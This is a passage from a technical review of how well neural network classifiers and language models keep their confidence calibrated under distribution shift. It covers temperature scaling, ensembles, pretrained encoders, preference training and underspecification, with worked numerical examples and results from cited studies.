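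Guo and colleagues, who proposed temperature scaling, found that it greatly reduced the ECE even though it adjusts only one number. The ECE of the 110-layer network fell from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, and that of a similar network fell from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, it fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction could make calibration much worse. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it had about 10,000 parameters to fit and only 5,000 held-out images.

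All of these results depend on the training, held-out and test images coming from the same distribution, which Guo and colleagues state as an assumption.

### Why the fitted temperature fails after a shift

Suppose the network in the example now receives noisy images. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and its typical logit gap shrinks a little, from 5 to 4.

| | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
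| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence without scaling | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Confidence with T = 2.3 | 90% | 85% |
| Confidence with T = 9.9 | 62% | 60% |

The temperature fitted on clean images reduces the network's overconfidence on noisy ones but leaves a gap of 25 points between confidence and accuracy. A temperature of 9.9 would calibrate the network on the noisy images but make it badly underconfident on clean ones. The held-out images contain no information about the noisy ones.

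The example depends on the logits staying large. A plausible reason they do is that the network's features, which respond to patterns such as edges, textures and parts of objects, still respond when the image is corrupted. For instance, noise adds fine, high-contrast detail, and a feature that usually responds to fur or gravel may respond just as strongly to that detail. The last layer weights these responses as it did in training, so it can produce a large logit for a class unrelated to the picture.

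Measurements on recent networks fit this account. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the strongest level of a standard set of corruptions. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%, and ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323. If the networks were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence fell by only 9 points, from about 97.5% to about 88%, while accuracy fell by 38.

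Temperature scaling fitted on clean images sometimes barely changes calibration on corrupted ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a classifier of satellite images, built on a pretrained model, whose ECE under added cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. This would happen if the fitted temperature were close to 1, as it is for a network already well calibrated on clean images. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

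One remedy is to add images unrelated to the task to the held-out set used to fit the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures until they made up about a tenth of that set. This improved calibration under shift on all eight collections, even for medical scans that look nothing like the textures. On several collections it also worsened calibration on unshifted images, sometimes substantially, as one would expect if the textures raised the temperature for every input.

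### The 2019 benchmark

A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues is still the standard comparison of methods under corruption. Its networks are old, but later studies have reused its design. For photographs, Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet. They tested these networks on images with 16 kinds of distortion, including blur and noise, each at five strengths, which makes 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

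They compared a single network with several ways of improving its confidence:

- temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on clean held-out images;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and averages the predictions of many such passes through one network, 128 in this case;
- a deep ensemble of ten networks;
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, and cheaper versions of this method and of dropout that treat only the last layer as uncertain.

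Accuracy fell for every method as the corruption got stronger, and the ensembles stayed the most accurate. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted test sets. An upper quartile of 0.288 means a quarter of those sets had an ECE of at least 0.288.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
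|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling cut the median calibration error on CIFAR-10 by more than half, but it was less effective where corruption did the most damage, and the ensembles were clearly better there. At the lower quartile of calibration error, dropout did slightly better than the ensembles on both data sets, so the case for ensembles depends on the harder corruptions. Five networks gave most of the gain, so ten were more than necessary, although going up to 50 still helped a little.

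ECE alone overstates how well dropout did. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), so it also penalizes a model that can't tell the classes apart. On ImageNet, the median Brier score was 0.667 for ensembles, 0.726 for temperature scaling, 0.733 for the single network and 0.754 for dropout. On this measure, Ovadia and colleagues' own ImageNet results contradict their conclusion that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling.

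Variational inference was the best method under shift on handwritten digits, even though it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 it was about as well calibrated as temperature scaling, and the last-layer versions did little or nothing for calibration. Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to get working on ImageNet at all, and they warn against using results on digits to choose a method for anything else.

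The ranking also changes on data other than photographs. In a test of ad-click prediction, Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by randomly replacing the values of categorical features. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 for a single network to 0.113, and an ensemble didn't improve it, at 0.100. The ensemble had a better Brier score than the single network, 0.366 compared with 0.385.

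Zamyatin and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 part of the benchmark with ensembles of four somewhat different networks and a shorter training schedule. They report both accuracy and ECE, averaged over five seeds. BatchEnsemble, in the last row, needs less compute and memory than an ordinary ensemble because its members share almost all their weights.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, strongest corruption | ECE, strongest corruption |
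|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Ensemble of four | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

Under the strongest corruption, the ensemble's calibration error is about a third lower than the single network's, but still nearly 30 times the ensemble's error on clean images. The ensemble is right 57.5% of the time, and its average confidence is about 78% if it is overconfident throughout. In that case, a user who trusted its calibration on clean images would expect about 22 errors in 100 such pictures and get more than 42. The ensemble is less than two points more accurate than the single network, so most of the improvement in calibration comes from lower confidence.

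Error was even higher in a harder test from the 2019 benchmark. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 classes absent from the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### How averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three networks trained from different seeds receive a badly blurred photograph of a frog, and the choice is between cat, frog and dog.

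| | Cat | Frog | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Network 2 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Network 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Each of the three networks is at least 86% confident, but their average puts only 35% on its leading class, which is wrong because the picture shows a frog. The ensemble's Brier score is still far better than a typical member's, at 0.65 compared with an average of 1.13 (lower is better). For every picture, the difference between these two scores exactly equals the variance of the members' probabilities summed over the classes, which here is 0.48.

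BatchEnsemble, whose members rarely disagree, provides little of this benefit. Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. For the ordinary ensemble, it rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 under the strongest corruption. For BatchEnsemble, it was only 0.008 under the strongest corruption, and calibration was close to a single network's.

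Averaging can also lower confidence too much. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If every member is well calibrated on clean images, the ensemble tends to be underconfident on them. This may be why the 2019 ensembles did slightly worse than dropout and temperature scaling on the milder corruptions of CIFAR-10.

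Earlier studies disagreed about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under the real shifts they studied, whichever correction they used. They drew each ensemble at random from a pool of networks with several architectures, so its members probably disagreed more than refits of a single architecture would.

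The order of averaging and temperature fitting also mattered. Fitting a temperature for each member and then averaging gave lower errors under shift, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the ensemble usually gave lower errors on ordinary images. Averaging first probably does worse under shift because a temperature fitted to an underconfident ensemble is below 1, which raises confidence even on shifted images, where it is already too high. Adding texture photographs to the held-out set, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse.

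*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off between ordinary deep ensembles and ensembles of Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights. The Bayesian ensembles did better on out-of-distribution measures, but the ordinary ensembles consistently did better on in-distribution test data once they were large enough.

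### One larger network instead of an ensemble

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might come from size and not from averaging different fits. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in their single networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the weights, and the test doesn't rule out that a different, better single network could match the ensemble.

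Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that an ensemble beats its own members. But they argue that a single network with the same performance on ordinary test data does equally well under shift, so averaging offers no special protection. They tested this on artificially corrupted images, on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are new test sets collected in the same way as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on CINIC-10, which has the classes of CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet.

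An ensemble of four 18-layer networks reached 94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, while one wider network reached 94.28% and 86.26%. Their Brier scores were practically the same, at 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. The two approaches also tended to help on the same pictures. Their per-picture improvements over a single 18-layer network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

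A broader test used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, along with new ones. Among single networks, performance on the original test set predicts performance on the shifted set quite closely. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles, including those that mixed four different architectures, followed the same relationship in accuracy, cross-entropy and Brier score. Averaging therefore gave no extra protection under shift beyond what the ensembles' performance on the original test set predicted.

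They also examined the disagreement between members. It was higher on shifted images, as others had found, but so was the uncertainty of each member on its own. Among pictures with the same average member uncertainty, members disagreed about equally on shifted and original images. The exceptions were scattered, mostly under artificial corruption. Disagreement therefore gave little sign of a shift that the members' own probabilities didn't already give. (What the spread of an ensemble estimates is a separate question.)

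The evidence is strong for accuracy and Brier score but weaker for calibration. Abe and colleagues could not test ECE in the same way, because a single network's ECE on the original images poorly predicts its ECE after a shift. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles had a lower ECE than single networks with the same ECE on the original images. For their main calibration test, they used a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet, a single network's value on the original images explained only 9% of the variation in its value on the new ones, so it means little that ensembles follow the same trend.

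Good calibration on clean images doesn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. In the 2019 benchmark, temperature-scaled networks were well calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images, but their upper-quartile calibration error under corruption was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensembles. The ensembles were also more accurate, so this comparison doesn't refute the claim about a network that matches an ensemble in every respect.

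Xia (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared ensembles with larger single networks of the same family on ImageNet-scale tasks, and found that ensembles gave more reliable improvements on out-of-distribution data. Xia also reduced the computation that ensembles need. Suppose a system accepts a prediction if its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise refers the image to a person. A second network will rarely change the decision if the first network's uncertainty is far from the threshold, so the system runs the second network only on images near the threshold. If these are a fifth of all images, the system averages 1.2 passes per image instead of 2. With this method, ensembles gave a better trade-off between computation and the quality of the uncertainty estimates than larger single networks did.

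This reply and the objection are compatible. A well-chosen single network can match an ensemble under shift, but making a network larger doesn't reliably achieve this. Abe and colleagues themselves call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

The time and computation an ensemble needs can still determine whether developers use one. Zamyatin and colleagues took an hour and a quarter to train an ensemble of four small networks, instead of 15 minutes. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that training or running several copies of a large pretrained model can require a prohibitive amount of computation, so developers often use deep ensembles only for moderate-sized networks trained from scratch.

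## Large pretrained models under distribution shift

The photograph classifiers in the 2019 benchmark started training from random weights. Developers now often start with a network already trained on millions of general images (pretraining) and continue training it on their own labelled pictures (fine-tuning). Some of these networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. Overconfidence is still common and sometimes severe on satellite images and in language models that have been trained to act as assistants.

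### Underconfident photograph classifiers

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three networks they call "current" (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet, a Swin Transformer and a Vision Transformer, or ViT). The current designs date from around 2022, and all three networks were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection, before fine-tuning on the usual 1,000 classes. But the ViT was pretrained on essentially the same collection, so the amount of pretraining data alone can't explain the differences between the groups.

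On ordinary ImageNet images, ConvNeXt was more accurate than the ViT but worse calibrated. It had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was only about 77%.

Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, made with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. As the corruption got stronger, the older networks' ECE rose, as in 2019. The current networks' ECE fell, even though they too made more mistakes. The same thing happened on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the current networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On the hard natural photographs of ImageNet-A, the current networks' ECE stayed about the same while the older networks' got much worse. (The makers of ImageNet-A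 chose pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the ResNet was at a disadvantage by design.)

In both groups, accuracy fell by more than confidence did on corrupted images. This made the older networks, which were already overconfident, even more so. But a network whose confidence starts 9 points below its accuracy can lose 9 points more accuracy than confidence before it becomes overconfident. A falling ECE therefore doesn't mean that the current networks judge corrupted images better than clean ones. Under severe shifts, ConvNeXt stayed underconfident, while other current networks became slightly overconfident.

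### Correcting an underconfident network

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence with a temperature above 1 and underconfidence with one below 1. Suppose a two-class network's typical logit gap is 1.5 on clean images and 1.2 on shifted ones, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 75%.

| | Clean images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Confidence without scaling | 82% | 77% |
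| Confidence with T = 0.68, fitted on clean images | 90% | 85% |
| Confidence with T = 2 | 68% | 65% |

If a developer assumes that neural networks are overconfident and sets the temperature T to 2, the calibration error on clean images rises from 8 points to 22. Fitting the temperature on clean images instead gives T = 0.68, which removes the error there. But the same temperature raises the error from 2 points to 10 on shifted images, where the network was almost calibrated by chance.

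Temperature scaling raised the EVA network's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two strongest levels of corruption, and it also worsened the network's calibration on ImageNetV2. For ConvNeXt, scaling cut the ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016 and improved calibration on ImageNetV2, but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Scaling improved the calibration of the ResNet and the ViT on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. Even so, the current networks had a lower ECE after scaling than the older ones, including under severe shifts.

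Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Average confidence minus accuracy is positive when the network is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident, so a developer should check the sign before using any method that only lowers confidence.

### Fine-tuning for other tasks

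The current networks lost their unusual behaviour when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them for medical images. On corrupted photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error for every network tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training, particularly pretraining on many similar images, rather than the architecture, but they didn't vary these factors separately. They also list regularization as a possible cause. Label smoothing, which limits logit gaps, could be part of the explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect here.

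Roschewitz and colleagues made a broader comparison of 420 networks. Some, spanning six architectures, were trained from random weights. Others were fine-tuned from DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without labels, or from CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images with captions. The medical tasks also included BiomedCLIP, pretrained on biomedical images and text. The fine-tuned networks were substantially better calibrated under shift, as measured by both ECE and Brier score. They were better calibrated even than networks trained from scratch with one of the strongest corrections applied. A further test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining and not from the larger size of the pretrained networks.

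Fine-tuned networks still benefited from correction. Temperature scaling with some texture photographs in the held-out set gave the best average of ordinary and shifted calibration on six of the eight collections. Textures tend to raise the fitted temperature, which suggests that most of these networks were overconfident under shift. Raising the temperature would be the wrong direction for ConvNeXt on ImageNet, but the overconfidence agrees with what Hekler and colleagues found after fine-tuning on skin lesions. The disagreement between the two studies therefore seems to come mostly from the task each network was last trained on.

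A more elaborate correction sets a separate temperature for each image, based on how far the image's features lie from those of known images. It improved calibration substantially on mammograms but did little on chest X-rays and two collections of everyday photographs. On tissue slides, it made calibration worse when combined with some other corrections.

Ensembles of three fine-tuned networks were also better calibrated than their members, and much better calibrated than ensembles of networks trained from scratch. As before, fitting the temperatures before averaging worked better under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results overall by fine-tuning several networks, scaling each one and then averaging.

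### Satellite images under cloud and noise

Pretraining gave much less protection in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of satellite images. The study tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. It kept their weights fixed and fitted a new linear output layer for each task. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. The table gives averages over four classification tasks, with cloud at the third of five levels.

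| | Satellite pretraining | Photograph pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| ECE, clean | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| ECE, cloud | 0.400 | 0.241 |
| ECE, cloud, after temperature scaling | 0.403 | 0.251 |

The two groups differed little on clean images. Under cloud, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell to 34%, and the encoders with satellite pretraining became more overconfident than the others. They had the larger ECE at every strength of cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. These encoders were nearly calibrated on clean images, so they had no underconfidence to offset the shift toward overconfidence. But even the underconfidence that ConvNeXt had on ImageNet would have been too small to offset a 50-point fall in accuracy.

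The satellite-pretrained encoders may have been overconfident because their features changed too little when images were corrupted. On a measure where 1 means that the features keep the same arrangement after corruption, these encoders averaged about 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61. If the features hardly change, the output layer's confidence hardly changes either, even when the corruption has removed the information needed for the right answer. Panopticon is a counterexample, because its features were also rigid but it was the least overconfident encoder measured. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't establish that satellite images were the cause.

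Calibration on clean images was almost no help in choosing an encoder that would be well calibrated on cloudy ones. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to about 0 for unrelated orders. It was 0.07 between the ECE rankings on clean and cloudy images, and 0.39 between the accuracy rankings.

A user also could not avoid the errors by discarding uncertain predictions. On clean images, accuracy rises when a person handles the 10% of images on which the model is least confident. This gain shrank to zero under stronger corruption because many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

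Averaging five output layers trained from different seeds helped only partly. For the Prithvi encoder, it lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The five layers all receive the same features and can differ only in how they weight them, so this is a weaker test than an ensemble of separately trained networks. The Gaussian-process layer that roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud also tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. All of these results are for fixed encoders, and full fine-tuning might change them.

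### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can measure the model's confidence in an answer by taking the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. Researchers can also prompt the model to write how likely its answer is to be right.

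*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the token score can be well calibrated when the stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A token score also measures something slightly different from correctness. If an answer has several correct wordings, a model may divide its probability among them and give each a low score.

The wording of the prompt also affects the token score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

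| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same ECE, but they err in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149, below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, above the accuracy in all 20. The same answers from the same models therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt used to compute the score. In eight combinations, switching prompts also reversed whether token scores or stated confidence had the lower ECE, which can explain why earlier studies disagreed about which is better.

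### Before and after preference training

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers first train it on example answers and then usually on preferences, raising the probability of answers people liked over answers they didn't. Some developers also train it on problems with checkable answers.

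*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their assistant versions on about 22,000 factual questions, using token scores. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, give the share of answers scoring at least 95% that were correct.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, assistant | Correct at 95% or more, base | Correct at 95% or more, assistant |
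|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors grew by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of that growth occurred because the assistants gave many more confident answers overall. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, confident errors rose from 38 to 596, while confident correct answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996. The shares in the table account for this increase and still show a clear loss of reliability, especially in the Qwen models and Mistral-7B.

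The prompts also differed. The base models saw a few worked examples, while the assistants received the question in their usual chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three assistants a plain prompt without the chat format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 92 and 18 confident errors. Without the chat format, about half of the increase over the base model remains for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and only a seventh for LLaMA-3-8B, yet Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. These shares are rough, because the paper's two comparisons give different counts for Qwen3-8B in chat format (1,768 and 924).

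Confident errors were most frequent on questions about fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Base models tended to give low scores to their answers about such subjects. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that an assistant had got confidently wrong, and on 68.4% of these questions the assistant kept giving the same false answer. A method that detects errors from variation among repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for assistants, barely better than guessing.

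### Why preference training raises confidence

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training, uses a loss with the same form as two-class cross-entropy. The loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), m is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a constant that developers choose. If each pair has one vote in the training data, the loss on that pair keeps falling as m grows.

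Pooling many votes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the data reflect this exactly. The loss is then lowest where σ(βm) = 0.7, which means βm = 0.85. With β = 0.1, a common setting, m is 8.5. A model that started out indifferent between the two would then choose A over B with odds of about 4,800 to 1, or 99.98% of the time.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. They chose four models that were poorly calibrated after preference training: Vicuna-7B and versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-7B trained with DPO. They then fitted two corrections, temperature scaling and further training on the correct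 answers, using questions from three collections. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the same collections and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they hadn't used in fitting.

| Model | Same collections: uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Further training | ARC-Challenge: uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
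| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling carried over well to ARC-Challenge for Llama and Vicuna but lost most of its benefit for Olmo2 and Mistral. Further training worked much better than temperature scaling for Olmo2 and Mistral, but no better for Llama and Vicuna. All four models were more accurate on ARC-Challenge than on the original collections, so these results show whether a correction transfers to new questions but not whether it still works on harder ones.

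Xiao and colleagues describe poor calibration after preference training as universal, but their selection of models can't support that claim, because they left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly for its decent calibration in their tests. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports notable overconfidence after preference training, but it appears to use the same four models, so it adds little independent evidence. Huang and colleagues measured a high ECE for the LLaMA-3.1-8B assistant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decent calibration that Xiao and colleagues found, since Huang and colleagues scored free-form answers and Xiao and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers.

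Another option is to limit m during preference training. Huang and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B and got up to 850 fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO, a 35.3% reduction. About 1,560 remained, roughly as many as the standard Mistral-7B assistant made. Five methods that don't change the weights, such as warning prompts and asking the model to check its answer, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when required to keep 97% of the correct answers.

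### Training models to state their confidence

Stated confidence is often too high as well. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports severe overconfidence both in ordinary assistants and in models further trained with a reward only for correct answers. Such a reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence accurately.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated probability of being correct and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model is right 60% of the time, always stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while always stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible for any fixed probability. The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct after training on a version of HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining several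 facts.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 16.4% | 0.79 | 47.8% | 0.48 |
| Reward for correct answers | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |

Rewarding only correct answers halved the ECE on HotpotQA, probably because the model answered more questions correctly rather than because its confidence estimates improved. A model with 62% accuracy would get the same ECE, 0.38, by stating 100% confidence every time. On the other tasks, both accuracy and ECE barely changed.

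Adding the penalty to a reward for correct answers lowered the ECE by about as much on unfamiliar tasks as on HotpotQA, but the ECE remained higher on the unfamiliar tasks. The average squared error on those tasks was 0.22 with the penalty and 0.48 without it. A model that stated 50% confidence in every answer would get 0.25.

A separate predictor of correctness may not transfer as well. In *Confidence Before Answering*, predictors that used a model's internal features or a second model as a judge could improve calibration on tasks similar to the ones they were fitted on, but the gains didn't consistently carry over to programming and factual questions.

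Larger and newer models have the same problem. ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models for their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer from any available knowledge. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had a worse Brier score than a baseline that guesses at random, with confidence set to its true chance of being right.

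## Models that tie on the test set and differ under shift

Developers usually choose between networks by their accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Networks that tie on this test can still behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. People often treat such models as equivalent. D'Amour and colleagues consider underspecification a key reason why models fail in use.

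### Two features that fit the training data equally well

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels using two features. The shape s is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's, and the background g is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so s and g always have the same value.

The classifier's logit gap in favour of "cow" is wₛs + w₉g, where wₛ is the weight on shape and w₉ the weight on background. This equals wₛ + w₉ for a cow on grass and −(wₛ + w₉) for a camel on sand, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A network with weights 6 and 0 has the same loss as one with weights 0 and 6 on every training picture and every ordinary test picture.

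Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step because the two features always have the same value in the training data. The sum of the weights grows, but their difference, w_s − w_g, keeps its initial value, which depends on the seed. For a cow on sand, s is 1 and g is −1, so the logit gap equals this difference.

The table shows three seeds up to the point where the weights sum to 6. After the shift, half the animals of each kind stand on the other kind's background.

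| Seed | Starting weights (shape, background) | Trained weights | Confidence on ordinary pictures | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 4, 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | −0.5, 1.5 | 2, 4 | 99.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1, 0 | 3.05, 2.95 | 99.8% | 52% | 100% |

Adding a few pictures of cows on sand would help, because the loss on those pictures falls only when the difference rises. The loss on more pictures of cows on grass would still depend only on the sum, so adding them would not help.

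Starting with tiny weights makes the differences between seeds tiny in this network, but not in every network. A simple stand-in for a two-layer network makes each weight the square of an underlying number that training adjusts. With small steps, gradient descent then preserves the ratio of the weights instead of their difference, so starting weights of 0.02 and 0.01 grow to 4 and 2.

Refits can also all rely on the wrong feature. Suppose the background takes the values +3 and −3, giving a stronger signal than shape. Starting from weights near zero, gradient descent raises the background's weight three times as fast as shape's. When the logit gap on ordinary pictures reaches 6, the weights are about 0.6 for shape and 1.8 for background, and the gap for a cow on sand is 0.6 − 5.4 = −4.8. The refit from every seed therefore gives "camel" a probability of about 99%.

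The 2022 journal version of D'Amour and colleagues' paper distinguishes underspecification from structural mismatch between the training and deployment domains. The original cow example shows underspecification, because a model that works on sand has the same training loss as one that doesn't. If the cow's outline were hidden in a tenth of the training pictures, the example would show structural mismatch, because the background would predict the labels better than shape does and selecting for lower training loss would favour a model that fails on sand.

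### Stress tests of networks that tie

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in ordinary training procedures. They trained the same kind of network several times on the same data with different random seeds and confirmed that the networks tied on the usual test set. They then compared the networks on stress tests, which are data sets chosen to probe a particular shift.

Fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was more than 2 points. Chance can't explain the larger figure, because if each network's errors were independent from one image to the next, 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points.

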